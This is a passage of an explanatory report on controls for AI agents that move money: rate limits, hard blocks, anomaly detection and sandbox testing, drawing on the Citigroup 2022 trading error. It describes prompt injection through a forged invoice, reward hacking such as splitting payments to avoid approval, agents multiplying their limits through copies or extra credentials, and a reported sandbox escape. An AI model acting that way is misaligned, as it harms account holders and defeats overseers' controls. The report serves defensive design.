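# Risk controls for financial agents: rate limits, anomaly detection and sandbox testing before deployment

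## What is a financial agent, and what must its controls contain?

A financial agent is an AI system that can place orders, make payments or move money by calling software tools. Most financial agents run on a large language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, and many act without a person approving each step. Retail brokers and payment companies now offer them to the public. An agent with access to an account can lose the money in it, so whoever deploys one needs controls. The main ones are limits enforced by software outside the model, detectors that flag unusual behaviour, and trials in a simulated environment before the agent handles real money.

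### How text becomes a transaction

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. It answers a question by generating text a fragment at a time. Because it only outputs text, it cannot move money by itself.

A second program, wrapped around the model, turns it into an agent. This program gives the model a list of tools, which are software functions that do things such as fetch a share price, open an email or submit a payment. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured passage that names the tool and gives the details it needs. The program carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next step. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a security review of published trading agents, Wang and Saxena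 (2026) contrast this loop of reasoning, acting and observing with a static model. *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026), a paper from the European Financial Services Round Table (EFR), describes the same change as a shift from "AI that answers" to "AI that acts".

Suppose a customer of the American broker Robinhood types "Buy $200 of Ford stock", an instruction that Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, gives as an example. In outline, the path to the market runs like this:

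1. The surrounding program puts the customer's sentence into the model's input, together with descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model writes a call to check the account. The program sends the call to the broker's server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside services, and the balance comes back as text.
3. The model writes another call, this time containing an order: an instruction to buy or sell a stated amount of an asset, sometimes only at a stated price or better.
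4. The broker's server checks that the agent has permission and that the account holds enough money. It then passes the order to the market or refuses it.
5. When another trader takes the other side, the order executes. The account now has a position, meaning the amount of an asset that it holds, and a confirmation goes back to the model.

A payment follows the same route, ending at a bank, a card network or a blockchain. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, describes one version called x402, which the crypto exchange Coinbase started. An agent asks a website for data, the site replies with the web's standard "payment required" code and a machine-readable bill, and the agent pays and repeats its request.

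The model has no direct access to the money. Its output goes to ordinary software, which can reject a call whatever the model has written. An instruction to the agent such as "never pay more than £5,000" cannot block a payment, because it is only one part of the input that influences the model's output.

### Which systems count, and how far they are in use

Mao and colleagues define an autonomous financial agent as a system that keeps control of assets or payment credentials over time, plans and executes transactions itself, needs no human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges and payment networks. Their definition excludes chatbots that only advise, older trading programs that follow fixed rules, and "co-pilots" that wait for a person to confirm. They also grade autonomy from level 0 to level 3. At level 0, the agent recommends and people act. At level 1,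 the agent may carry out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits. At level 2, it can make a broad range of transactions, and people review its work periodically. At level 3, people set goals and constraints, and the agent runs a whole portfolio.

Defining a financial agent by whether it needs human approval is awkward in practice. Robinhood's customers can choose whether their agent must ask before each trade, so the same product could count as a financial agent or not depending on a setting. It is simpler to count any system that itself calls the order or payment tool, and to treat human approval as one of the controls on it.

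Trading agents have spread fastest among retail customers. Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own agents in May 2026, and according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, these agents could trade and read an account's value, positions and order history. In late September the company extended ready-made agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Roberts reports that, by the company's count, more than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents, which is a better measure of use than the number with access. Robinhood also says agents are "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, a figure so high for that number of accounts that it probably includes requests such as balance checks. Coinbase and the brokers eToro and Public also let customers connect agents.

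Professional firms look more cautious. In June, a consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, reported little evidence of firms using generative AI for fully autonomous trading (*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2026). Firms were exploring agents that scan news, generate trading signals and prepare instructions for execution. Banks and funds have traded by algorithm for decades, but with programs whose rules people wrote in advance.

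Payment agents are at an earlier stage. *Big Firms Bet on Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Payments* (Shaffer, 2025), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, noted that some of the largest payment firms had launched products by December 2025. Four months later, the International Monetary Fund note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026) still called such systems emerging. Robinhood gives the agent a virtual credit card. According to The Paypers' *Robinhood launches agentic trading and credit card*, the customer must set a spending limit before the agent can start and can choose to approve each purchase manually. Protocols for agents that pay other agents are even newer. Mao and colleagues found that most were in draft or early adoption at the start of 2026, and cite an unaudited figure of just over $3 million for agent-to-agent transactions on one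 platform that had no escrow.

AI is common in back-office work such as processing claims, reconciling accounts and investigating fraud, but much of it never moves money. One large bank in the FSB draft runs an agent that watches for new fraud patterns and proposes detection rules. The agent can do damage, but it cannot make payments. It has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and analysts approve every rule before it takes effect.

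A back-office agent becomes a financial agent when one of its tools connects to the bank. Suppose an agent in a company's accounts department pays 200 supplier invoices in an eight-hour day, averaging £2,000 each. It reads the invoices as they arrive by email, checks them against the company's purchase records, looks up each supplier's bank details and submits the payments through the bank's interface without anyone approving each one. Later calculations use this hypothetical example.

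### What can go wrong

The simplest kind of failure is a mistake. The invoice agent might misread a decimal point or pay a quotation as if it were a bill. Long tasks make mistakes more likely because, as the FSB observes, an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and can err at any of them. Unclear instructions from the people in charge also make mistakes more likely.

An adversary can manipulate an agent through prompt injection, which is text placed in material the agent reads that the agent then treats as an instruction. It works because the model receives its owner's instructions and outside material, such as a supplier's invoice, as one stream of text, with no dependable barrier between them. JPMorganChase's *Securing the next generation of AI agents* (2026) describes agents as blurring the line between data and instructions. A fraudster could send the accounts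 department an invoice with a line in tiny print that directs the reader to ignore the supplier register and pay a different account. A model may comply with this instruction, even though a clerk would find it odd. Wang and Saxena cite tests in which injection through outside content still succeeded against recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

An attacker can also lie to an agent. In 2000 a fake press release cut the value of Emulex, an American technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. When Wang and Saxena showed that release to three current language models, each managing a shareholding, all three sold the whole position. The release contained no hidden instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions would not have flagged it.

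JPMorganChase singles out agents that process untrusted material, have access to sensitive data and are authorized to act externally, a combination that security engineers call the "lethal trifecta". The invoice agent has all three traits, as does almost any agent that pays bills, because the bills it processes are written by outsiders. Fixed-rule software has made payments for years without this weakness. Mao and colleagues say the new element is the combination of autonomous payment with open-ended reasoning and attacks in ordinary language.

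An agent may also break a rule to meet its target, with no outsider involved. One example in the FSB draft is reward hacking, in which a system finds a shortcut that raises its score without achieving what its designers intended. If the company judges the invoice agent by the share of bills it pays on time, the agent might skip the check against purchase records, or split a payment that needs a manager's approval into smaller ones that do not, while each step looks competent. The board's final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, gives this problem more weight than the draft did. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the board removed a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change matters for the design of controls because a firm cannot count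 on an agent to follow the unwritten rules that an employee would take for granted.

Software faults can lose money even when the model makes no error. If the connection drops after the bank has accepted a payment but before the confirmation returns, a badly written program will send the payment again. Another risk on the FSB list is that an AI supplier may replace the underlying model without adequate notice, leaving the firm running an agent it has not tested. Controls can also be missing from the code. Wang and Saxena compared seven academic trading agents with the papers and documentation that describe them, and found that four lacked a component included in the description. One of the four, QuantAgent, lacked the agent responsible for risk.

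The last kind of failure requires many agents. Wang and Saxena argue that builders copy a few published designs, which share models and news feeds, so one shock reaches all of them together. They cite a measurement from a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters provided about as much independent judgement as 1.4 independent forecasters would. Each agent could stay within its own limits while the group sold the same share in the same minute. Invoice agents face a similar risk, because a forged invoice that deceives one company's agent will probably deceive every agent built on the same model. For live markets, the danger remains a conjecture. Roberts discusses Robinhood's agents moving into or out of an asset together only as a hypothetical.

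### Why speed and finality raise the cost

People make most of these errors too. A clerk who has the wrong bank details for a supplier makes one bad payment, perhaps a few, before someone calls. An agent repeats the error as fast as its software runs. The FSB considers it impractical for people to watch agents' decisions in real time as firms run more of them. Robinhood warns in its risk disclosure, quoted by The Decoder, that AI-driven strategies can be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

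Damage from a financial agent is often harder to undo than to notice. A company that has paid the wrong account usually needs the recipient's cooperation to get its money back, and a fraudster will not cooperate. A transfer on a public blockchain generally has no operator who could reverse it. Card payments are easier to reverse because the cardholder can dispute them. After a trade executes, the owner can sell what the agent bought, but only at the current market price, which the agent's own orders may have moved. The loss therefore depends heavily on how fast money can leave the account and how long the outflow continues.

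### Where each control acts

Sandbox trials before deployment let the firm find recurrent mistakes and deliberately attack the agent while errors cause no losses. They cannot prove that the agent will be safe once deployed, because its wrong actions may appear only in a live environment, as the FSB points out, and because the agent itself changes. According to the final guidance quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), an agent's behaviour can shift when it gains new tools or receives new prompts.

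Limits apply before each transaction, when a tool call reaches the software that would carry it out. A cap sets the largest payment or position allowed, and a rate limit sets how many payments, or how much total value, can go through in a given period. Neither depends on why a payment is wrong. A cap blocks an oversized payment whether it came from a misread decimal point or a forged invoice, but it does not block a wrong payment of ordinary size.

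Detection during operation addresses that gap. An anomaly detector compares the agent's behaviour with a baseline and raises an alarm when the two differ enough, for instance when an unusual share of payments goes to new bank accounts. A person or an automatic rule must then stop the agent, and money can keep leaving until that happens. JPMorganChase argues more generally that careful work at the building stage still matters, but controls must also operate at the point of execution.

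Robinhood's product is an incomplete version of the arrangement. The agent trades from a separate account, so it can spend only what the customer has moved there, and the customer can limit how much it trades at a time. In the version launched in May, the customer gets a notification after every trade and can disconnect the agent at any moment. Detecting a problem therefore depends largely on the customer reading the notifications.

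### Three meanings of "sandbox"

Programmers use "sandbox" to mean an isolated software environment in which code can run without reaching the files or networks outside. Wang and Saxena use the word this way when they report that two of their seven code releases run model-written code directly on the host machine, without a sandbox. In finance, it can also mean a simulated market or bank, with invented accounts and prices that respond to the agent's orders. Supervisors use "regulatory sandbox" to mean a scheme for trying products under official oversight, sometimes with real customers, who can lose real money.

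From here on, "sandbox" alone means an isolated test environment with simulated accounts, tools or markets and no real money, and the supervisors' scheme is called by its full name. A sandbox test can fail because the simulated market is too crude to reveal much about trading, even if the environment is perfectly sealed. It can also fail because the environment leaks, which is dangerous in itself. According to CNA, OpenAI's technology escaped a controlled testing environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

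## How do limits outside the model bound a loss?

A spending limit in an agent's prompt influences the model but cannot block a payment. To keep to a written limit of £60,000 an hour, the invoice agent would have to track and correctly add up its payments, and agents have broken limits like this in sandbox tests described later. A separate program can keep a running total and refuse any payment that would exceed the limit. The program only compares the total with the limit, so the model's reasoning does not affect the result.

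The agent must not be able to get around the program that enforces the limit. If the agent holds the bank credentials, or has a tool that can edit the running total, it can bypass the limit. Giving the credentials only to the limiting program is safer, because every payment then has to pass through it.

Wang and Saxena checked seven code releases of trading agents and found that none enforces a position limit or a stop-loss (a rule that closes a position once it has lost a set amount) outside the model. None contains code for sending orders to a market either, so a user who connects one to a brokerage account has to write both the order code and the limits. The agent will still trade if the user leaves out the limits.

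### The token bucket

A common way to build a rate limit is the token bucket, which comes from computer networking. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter, describes an imaginary bucket that fills with tokens at a steady rate and overflows when full. Each packet of data costs the sender tokens. For payments, a token can stand for one payment or for one pound. The bucket has two settings: its capacity b, which is the most it can hold, and its refill rate r. When a payment request arrives, the limiter works like this:

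1. It multiplies r by the time since the last request and adds that many tokens, discarding any above b.
2. It compares the contents of the bucket with the cost of the payment, which is one token under a count limit and the value in pounds under a value limit.
3. If the bucket holds enough, the limiter subtracts the cost and sends the payment to the bank.
4. If it does not, the limiter leaves the bucket as it is and holds the payment back.

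In one of the chapter's examples, a full bucket holds four tokens and gains one every three milliseconds, while a packet arrives every millisecond. The first five packets get through. The sixth fails because the bucket holds only two thirds of a token when it arrives.

The total that gets through in a period of length T is at most b + rT, however the agent times its requests. The agent can spend only the tokens in the bucket at the start of the period, which number at most b, and those added during it, which number at most rT. Aboul-Magd's *T-Spec Examples for Audio-Video Bridging* gives the same formula for network traffic and applies it to any interval, which matters here because an agent can go wrong at any time.

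The invoice agent normally makes 25 payments an hour, worth £50,000 in total. Suppose the company caps each payment at £10,000 and adds a count limit with b = 20 payments and r = 30 payments an hour. The normal rate of 25 payments an hour is within this limit. But in ten minutes a manipulated agent can make 20 + 30 × 1/6 = 25 payments of £10,000 each, for a total of £250,000, or five hours' ordinary spending.

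A value limit is much tighter. With b = £40,000 and r = £60,000 an hour, at most £50,000 can leave in ten minutes and £100,000 in an hour, which still allows the usual £50,000 an hour. The two limits are identical for payments of £2,000, because 20 such payments come to £40,000 and 30 come to £60,000. They differ when payments are larger than usual, and a fraudster has an incentive to request large ones. Splitting a payment does not help the fraudster, since ten payments of £1,000 use as many tokens as one of £10,000.

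Over a longer period, the refill rate matters more than the capacity. In an eight-hour day, the value limit allows £40,000 + 8 × £60,000 = £520,000, while normal spending is £400,000. The textbook chapter describes the usual remedy of applying two buckets at once, so that the total has to stay within both limits. A small bucket restrains bursts, and a larger one with a slower refill restrains the average. The company could similarly add a limit of £450,000 a day.

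Genuine and forged invoices draw on the same tokens. If ordinary business continues at £50,000 an hour, wrong payments can take at most £40,000 plus £10,000 an hour before the limiter starts to hold back payments to real suppliers, and then somebody is likely to ask why. However, a single forged invoice for £2,000 fits within every limit described so far.

### Fixed and sliding windows

The company could set the same hourly maximum of £100,000 more simply with a fixed window. It would add up what the agent pays between nine and ten o'clock, refuse any payment that would take the total above £100,000, and reset the total to zero at ten. But the agent could still pay £100,000 at 9:59 and another £100,000 at 10:01. Arcjet's *Rate-limiting algorithms compared*, a software vendor's guide, warns of this doubling at the boundary.

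A moving window closes the gap by logging every payment and adding up those made in the past 60 minutes. A sliding-window counter approximates that sum from two hourly totals. At 10:15, it adds three quarters of the total for nine to ten o'clock to everything spent since ten, which assumes that payments were spread evenly through the earlier hour. If an agent spent its whole £100,000 at 9:59, the counter would include only £75,000 of it, although all of it was spent in the past 60 minutes.

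The table gives the most that can leave the account if the agent exploits each limiter as fully as possible.

| Limiter | In ten minutes | In an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, £100,000 an hour | £200,000 | £200,000 |
| Sliding-window counter, £100,000 an hour | about £117,000 | nearly £200,000 |
| Moving window, £100,000 an hour | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Token bucket, b = £40,000, r = £60,000 an hour | £50,000 | £100,000 |

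Web engineers often accept the looser methods because they must count enormous numbers of requests. *Rate Limiting Strategies*, a guide for the open-source library `limits`, recommends the fixed window where memory is short and occasional bursts are acceptable, and the moving window where the limit has to be exact. Cloudflare's *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* explains that the company chose sliding windows partly because a bucket's two settings are hard to tune. Neither reason matters much for payments, because a log of 200 payments a day takes up almost no memory, and the bucket's second setting allows a busy hour without letting the agent spend the whole hour's money in one minute.

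### Limits for trading

A payment can lose no more than its own value, so a limit on outflow bounds the loss directly. A trade exchanges money for an asset, and the loss depends on prices, so trading firms use several kinds of limit together.

A price limit sets the worst price at which an order may execute. Without one, a large buy order keeps filling at higher and higher prices until it is complete. A position cap sets the most the agent may hold. If the cap is $1 million and the price falls by 10%, the holding loses at most $100,000.

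A position cap alone doesn't bound losses, because an agent can lose money by trading repeatedly without ever holding much. Markets quote one price for buying an asset and a slightly lower price for selling it, and the gap is called the spread. With a spread of 0.1%, an agent that buys $1 million of shares and immediately sells them loses about $1,000, even if the quotes don't move. An agent stuck in a loop that makes 100 of these round trips an hour loses about $100,000 an hour, while its position never exceeds $1 million.

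A turnover limit, which is a rate limit on the value traded, limits how fast the loop can lose money. Each round trip, one purchase and one sale, counts as $2 million of turnover. If the firm sets a token bucket with b = $10 million and r = $10 million an hour, the agent can make at most ten round trips in the first hour, losing about $10,000, and can lose about $5,000 an hour after that. These figures hold only while the spread stays at 0.1%, and spreads tend to widen when markets are under stress.

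The remaining kind is a loss limit, which automatically blocks new orders once the account has fallen by a set amount from a reference level. A loss limit of $20,000 would stop the looping agent after 20 round trips, or 12 minutes. It works for any cause of loss, including ones nobody anticipated, but only after the account has lost the money. The loss can also exceed the limit if prices jump, for example when a company publishes bad results overnight. Blocking new orders leaves the existing position open, and it can keep losing value. If the rule also sells the position, it sells at whatever price the market offers. Wang and Saxena tested loss limits in a simulated crash, and a later section covers the results.

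### Hard blocks and soft alerts

A hard block stops an action, while a soft alert gives a warning but lets a person or the agent continue. Citigroup's London trading arm had both in place on 2 May 2022, when one of its traders accidentally tried to sell $444 billion of European shares. The two British regulators that fined the firm, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, later published long accounts of what each control did.

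The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that the trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index. Each unit was worth more than $7,600. The trader then checked a field that should have displayed the value of the basket. The data feed behind it was down, so the software used a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right to the trader.

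At 8:56 a warning box opened with 711 messages. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 hard blocks among them and the rest as soft alerts. They all appeared in one list that showed 18 lines at a time. The soft alert for the basket's total value was at the bottom, and because of the missing data it gave no figure. The trader overrode the soft alerts without scrolling through them. A second box then correctly gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

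Hard blocks on individual orders had by then stopped 58 of the 349 orders, worth $248 billion. The firm's execution system rejected seven more and began to execute the other 284, worth $189 billion, in small slices spread over the day. Automatic controls suspended 242 of them during the selling. At 9:07 the trader noticed an unexpected position and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10. In those 14 minutes the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside Britain had dropped just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the start.

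Slicing the order helped limit the loss. Orders are usually sliced to get a better price, but here the slicing also worked as a rate limit, and less than 1% of the $189 billion reached the market before the trader cancelled. The staff who were supposed to watch the orders did not help limit the loss. One desk, covering for colleagues on leave, did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and its warning email went out 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

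The FCA's account lists the limits in force that morning and the changes the firm made within two weeks.

| What the limit measured | Level on 2 May 2022 | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the whole basket | Soft alert at $100 million, no hard block | Hard block at $4 billion |
| Value of each order | Soft alert at $50 million, hard block at $2 billion | Hard block at $250 million |
| Order size against the share's average daily trading | Soft alert at 30%, no hard block on this route | Hard block at 95% |
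| Price move since the order arrived | Suspension at 15% | Suspension at 5% |

According to the FCA, either of the two missing hard blocks would have stopped the entire basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on basket value since 2013, but nobody had extended it to London. Even the new $4 billion limit is nearly 70 times what the trader meant to sell. A mistaken $3 billion basket would pass it, and the narrower limits on each order would have to stop it.

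If the limiter responds to an agent's oversized payment with a soft alert and accepts a second call marked "override", the model decides whether the payment goes through, and the limit constrains it no more than an instruction in the prompt would. The alert therefore has to go to a person. That person needs to see the total first, then a short list of reasons, because a reviewer who has to approve hundreds of an agent's actions in a single dialog box is in the same position as the trader with 711 warnings.

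### Adding up across agents and accounts

The hard block of $2 billion per order would have let a basket of 349 orders reach $698 billion. Even after the block was lowered to $250 million, the same basket could still reach $87 billion. Limits on single actions or single agents therefore need to be paired with a limit on the total.

*Token Bucket Rate Limiting* states this as a rule: if N senders are each limited by a bucket with capacity b and refill rate r, their combined total is limited only by a bucket with capacity Nb and refill rate Nr. Ten invoice agents, each with the £40,000 bucket, can pay out £500,000 in ten minutes and £1 million in an hour. The chapter adds that the senders use the full combined capacity only when they all burst at the same instant. That is rare in a network, but invoice agents that run on one model and receive the same forged invoice could easily do it.

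The company can prevent this by making all ten agents draw on one shared bucket at the bank account, and giving each agent a smaller bucket of its own so that one cannot use up everyone's allowance. The limiter must check the shared bucket and subtract the payment in a single indivisible step, which programmers call an atomic operation. Otherwise, if £10,000 is left and two agents ask to pay £8,000 each at the same moment, the limiter might read the balance for both before it subtracts either payment, and both would go through. Cloudflare says it also preferred windows because its database could not perform a bucket's several steps atomically.

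A limit's effect also depends on what the limiter counts as one agent. Arcjet advises tying a limit to a stable identifier. An agent can multiply its own limit if it gets another full allowance each time it opens a new wallet, starts a copy of itself or uses a second set of credentials.

### Retries and duplicate payments

A rate limit will not stop an agent from paying a bill twice after a dropped connection, because two payments of £2,000 look like ordinary business.

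The standard defence against duplicate payments is an idempotency key, a unique label that the software attaches to a payment before the first attempt. If a second request arrives with the same label, the bank returns the result of the first and moves no money. The software has to derive the label from the invoice, for instance by combining the supplier's number with the invoice number. If it makes a new label for each tool call instead, and the agent mistakenly starts a second payment for the same invoice, the bank will treat the request as new and pay it.

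The limiter should count a payment's tokens as spent until the bank confirms that the payment failed. If it returns the tokens whenever a request times out, an agent on a bad connection can send far more than b + rT, because some payments that timed out still went through.

### When the limiter fails or someone loosens it

A limiter is software and can crash, lose its database or run out of data. Its builder has to decide whether it then fails open, letting requests through unchecked, or fails closed, blocking all of them.

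A rate limiter that protects money should fail closed, meaning that it blocks requests when it breaks, since an attacker who could crash it would otherwise remove the limit. An engineer who copies a standard web limiter into a payment agent may get one that fails open and lets requests through. Web companies have good reasons for that design when the limiter protects the availability of a service. The payment company Stripe, for example, limits how many requests each customer's software can make, so that one runaway script cannot slow the service for everyone else. Tarjan, in *Scaling your API with rate limiters*, describes how Stripe's engineers built these limits so that a bug in the limiter, or the loss of its database, would leave requests unaffected. They also included a switch for turning the limiters off.

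Without market data, Citigroup's soft alert on basket value could not calculate the total. It displayed a message about this but still let the trader continue, so in effect it failed open. A safer rule is to treat any value the software cannot calculate as over the limit.

If the limiter fails closed, an outage stops every payment, though the company can still let people pay urgent bills by hand. Trading agents need an exception to this rule. A broken limiter should block new purchases but still let the firm cancel orders and reduce positions, because otherwise the firm can't exit its positions during the outage.

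More often, limits weaken because somebody changes them. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing, Citigroup raised the price move at which it suspended an order from 5% to 15%. It did not review the setting again until after the mistaken order more than two years later. The control suspended eight orders that morning, and the FCA found that it would have suspended more at 5%. The Prudential Regulation Authority also reports that between January 2020 and February 2021 the firm's equity derivatives traders changed one order-size limit 985 times without the approval that the firm's policy required. An expiry date on the increase would have avoided the first problem. The second calls for a system that prevents people and agents from changing the limits that restrain them.

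Testing can find such gaps only if it follows a transaction from start to finish. Citigroup tested each of its systems separately, and the regulator criticized the bank for never testing an order's path across all of them. For the invoice agent, such a test would send an oversized payment from the model's tool call to a dummy bank, then repeat this with the limiter's database switched off.

### The cost of blocking genuine transactions

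A tight limit holds back some legitimate payments. The invoice agent pays 25 bills in an average hour, but bills bunch up at the end of the month. If 60 invoices of £2,000 arrive at nine o'clock, the value limit lets 20 through at once and the last one leaves after 80 minutes. Few suppliers would notice the delay. A £45,000 insurance premium needs a person's approval because it exceeds both the £10,000 cap and the £40,000 maximum the bucket can hold.

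The chapter on token buckets gives three ways to treat traffic over the limit: delay it, drop it or mark it for special handling. Delay works for invoices but poorly for trades, since the price may have moved by the time the order goes out. Refusing a trade outright at least makes it clear to the agent that the order was not placed. For a financial agent, marking a transaction means sending it to a person.

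Blocking part of a linked transaction can itself cause a loss. The Prudential Regulation Authority describes a case from May 2018 in which a Citigroup desk had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its limit of €20 million per order. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and got the first part, for 2 million shares, into the closing auction without a price limit. They did not see the rejected sale until the auction had closed. The one-sided purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million. The exchange's cap worked as intended, but applying it to the two halves separately led to the loss. An agent that retries any order that returns an error could easily repeat the staff's mistake.

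A firm can estimate how much a limit would disrupt legitimate payments before switching it on. Stripe first runs each new limiter in a mode that records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing, and Tarjan recommends using those records to adjust the thresholds. The invoice company could similarly test its limit against last year's payments. If the £40,000 bucket would have delayed 30 invoices, none by more than two hours, the limit would cause little disruption. The payroll would need a separate limit if the bucket would have stopped it.

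### Spending limits that users can set today

Payment companies have started to write spending limits into the protocols that agents use. The best documented of these is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced. It is built around the mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user has authorized. Before an agent makes a purchase while the user is away, the user signs an open payment mandate with constraints such as a budget and the permitted cards or accounts. A guide from the company Eco lists further constraints in version 0.2 of the protocol, including a range of amounts, permitted payees, a range of dates and rules for repeat purchases. PayPal also mentions product categories. The open mandate carries the agent's public key, which ties the permission to that agent. A closed mandate authorizes one specific amount for one finished checkout.

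A mandate can prevent overspending only if some company checks it before the money moves. AP2 passes the payment mandate to the provider of the payment credential, the card network and the merchant's payment processor, and its specification sets out what each party must verify. A budget that covers several purchases also needs a running total. One shop has no record of what the agent has spent in another, so a party that handles all the payments, such as the credential provider, must keep the total. The specification also lets mandates be used as evidence in disputes, which helps the user recover money after a loss. It is hard to judge so far how much protection this gives in practice, since Mao and colleagues found no widely adopted reference implementation of AP2 in early 2026.

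Other services rely on prefunding, which is cruder and easier to trust. VentureBeat reports that Skyfire, a San Francisco start-up, lets users fund an agent's account and set spending limits on it. The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, supports sessions in which the payer locks up a deposit and the agent draws on it with signed vouchers. Mao and colleagues rate it the most mature of the agent-payment protocols they compared.

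A prefunded account is a token bucket, as described above, with a refill rate of zero. If the account cannot borrow, the agent can lose at most the balance, b, however long the problem lasts. With automatic top-ups, the top-up rate becomes the refill rate, and the possible loss again grows with time.

Robinhood's customers fund a separate account for their agent. A customer who puts in $500 can lose no more than that from trading, as long as the account holds no borrowed money. This doesn't limit how fast the money is lost, so an agent in a loop of bad trades could lose much of the $500 before the customer reads the first notification.

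## How does anomaly detection notice an agent going wrong, and how fast?

Suppose the accounts department loses £10,000 an hour to forged invoices. Its total spending then averages £60,000 an hour, which equals the refill rate of the bucket described above, so the limiter delays a few payments at most. An anomaly detector can find the fraud, and the loss depends on how long that takes.

### What the detector watches

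Some warning signs are visible in a single payment. The invoice agent might pay £9,500 to a supplier that usually charges £800, send money to a bank account it has never paid before, or pay a bill at three in the morning. Other signs appear only across many payments, such as a rising hourly total, a burst of orders or a growing share of money going to new accounts.

*Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tests fraud detectors for agents that spend money. Srivastava and Paul point out that a check on an agent's history can't block requests whenever information is missing, as a check on a single request can, because every new agent lacks a history and would be blocked. They recommend keeping the history by agent rather than by session. In the real payment records they examined, every payment carried an identifier for the agent, but fewer than one in 200 carried one for the session.

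The order of tool calls can also reveal a problem. If the invoice agent skips the purchase records, the run is suspicious even if the payment looks ordinary. *TrajAD* (2026), a framework for checking agents' action sequences, notes that filters that inspect each tool call alone miss endless loops and redundant steps. The company can watch for these problems without seeing the agent's private reasoning. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a detector that uses only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can record. This suits a firm whose supplier keeps the agent's prompts secret.

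When an agent talks to customers, the detector can also track drift across a conversation. For example, a customer might start by asking about a loan and, several messages later, cite an approval code that nobody issued.

### Building a baseline

A baseline describes normal behaviour, often by an average and a standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from the average. The company could build one for hourly spending as follows:

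1. It records the agent's spending for several weeks while a person checks the payments, so that fraud does not enter the record as normal.
2. It removes predictable patterns, such as the month-end rush, by comparing each hour with similar hours.
3. It calculates the average and standard deviation of what remains.
4. It sets the alarm threshold on this clean record, then measures false alarms on later clean data.

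The last step, testing on fresh data, guards against overestimating how well the detectors work. Srivastava and Paul set their thresholds to flag at most 10% of legitimate sessions, and in this test the detectors flagged 6.5%.

A baseline goes out of date when the agent changes. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built a monitor from healthy runs of agents using the language model Qwen 2.5, then applied it to agents using Llama 3.1 with the same tasks and tools. The monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs. It ranked a failed run as more anomalous than a healthy one only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Rebuilding the baseline on Llama runs raised that ranking figure to 88.5%. A supplier that replaces the model without notice can therefore make the firm's detector useless the same day. Until the firm has a new baseline, it has to rely on tighter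 limits.

A continuously updated baseline adapts to such changes, but Srivastava and Paul warn that a dishonest seller can exploit this by raising prices gradually until the detector treats the higher price as normal. Comparing the bill with the seller's publicly advertised price is safer, because to avoid detection the seller would have to raise that price for all its customers.

### Fixed rules and outlier scores

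A fixed rule raises an alarm when a predefined condition is met, such as a change to a supplier's bank details within the past week. Rules work well for obvious cases. *An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking* (2026) uses them for frauds in which each event looks abnormal by itself, such as withdrawals with a cloned card, and adds statistical models for patterns that build up over time.

Rules can also check an agent's work. Dubey wrote one that uses the tool results an agent received to recalculate the total it reported, which caught 60% of failed runs. Adding a second rule, which confirms that the agent made every required tool call, raised this to 96%, and neither rule flagged any of 63 healthy runs. On the same runs, Dubey's statistical monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of healthy runs. For invoices, the equivalent check matches each bill to a purchase record before payment.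 Where such a check is possible, it should come before any statistical monitoring, although it finds only the errors its author anticipated.

An outlier score measures how far an observation lies from the rest, so people don't have to predict as much of what could go wrong. If a supplier's bills average £800 with a standard deviation of £300, a bill for £9,500 is 29 standard deviations above the average. Other methods combine many measurements. An isolation forest, for example, splits the data at random and gives high scores to points that take only a few splits to separate from the rest.

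These scores work less well on sequences of actions. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) converted each step of an agent's plan into numbers, averaged them and applied an isolation forest. This method caught 70% of the faulty plans, but only 43% of its alarms were right. About 46% of the plans in the test were faulty, so flags raised at random would have been right slightly more often. Averaging hides one bad step among several good ones. The result is weak evidence about payment amounts, where a single extreme number stands out.

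### The cumulative-sum test

The £10,000 leak produces no extreme number. Hourly spending normally averages £50,000, and if its standard deviation is £10,000, an hour at £60,000 is unremarkable. Many such hours in succession are another matter. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the small deviations:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k), starting from S_0 = 0

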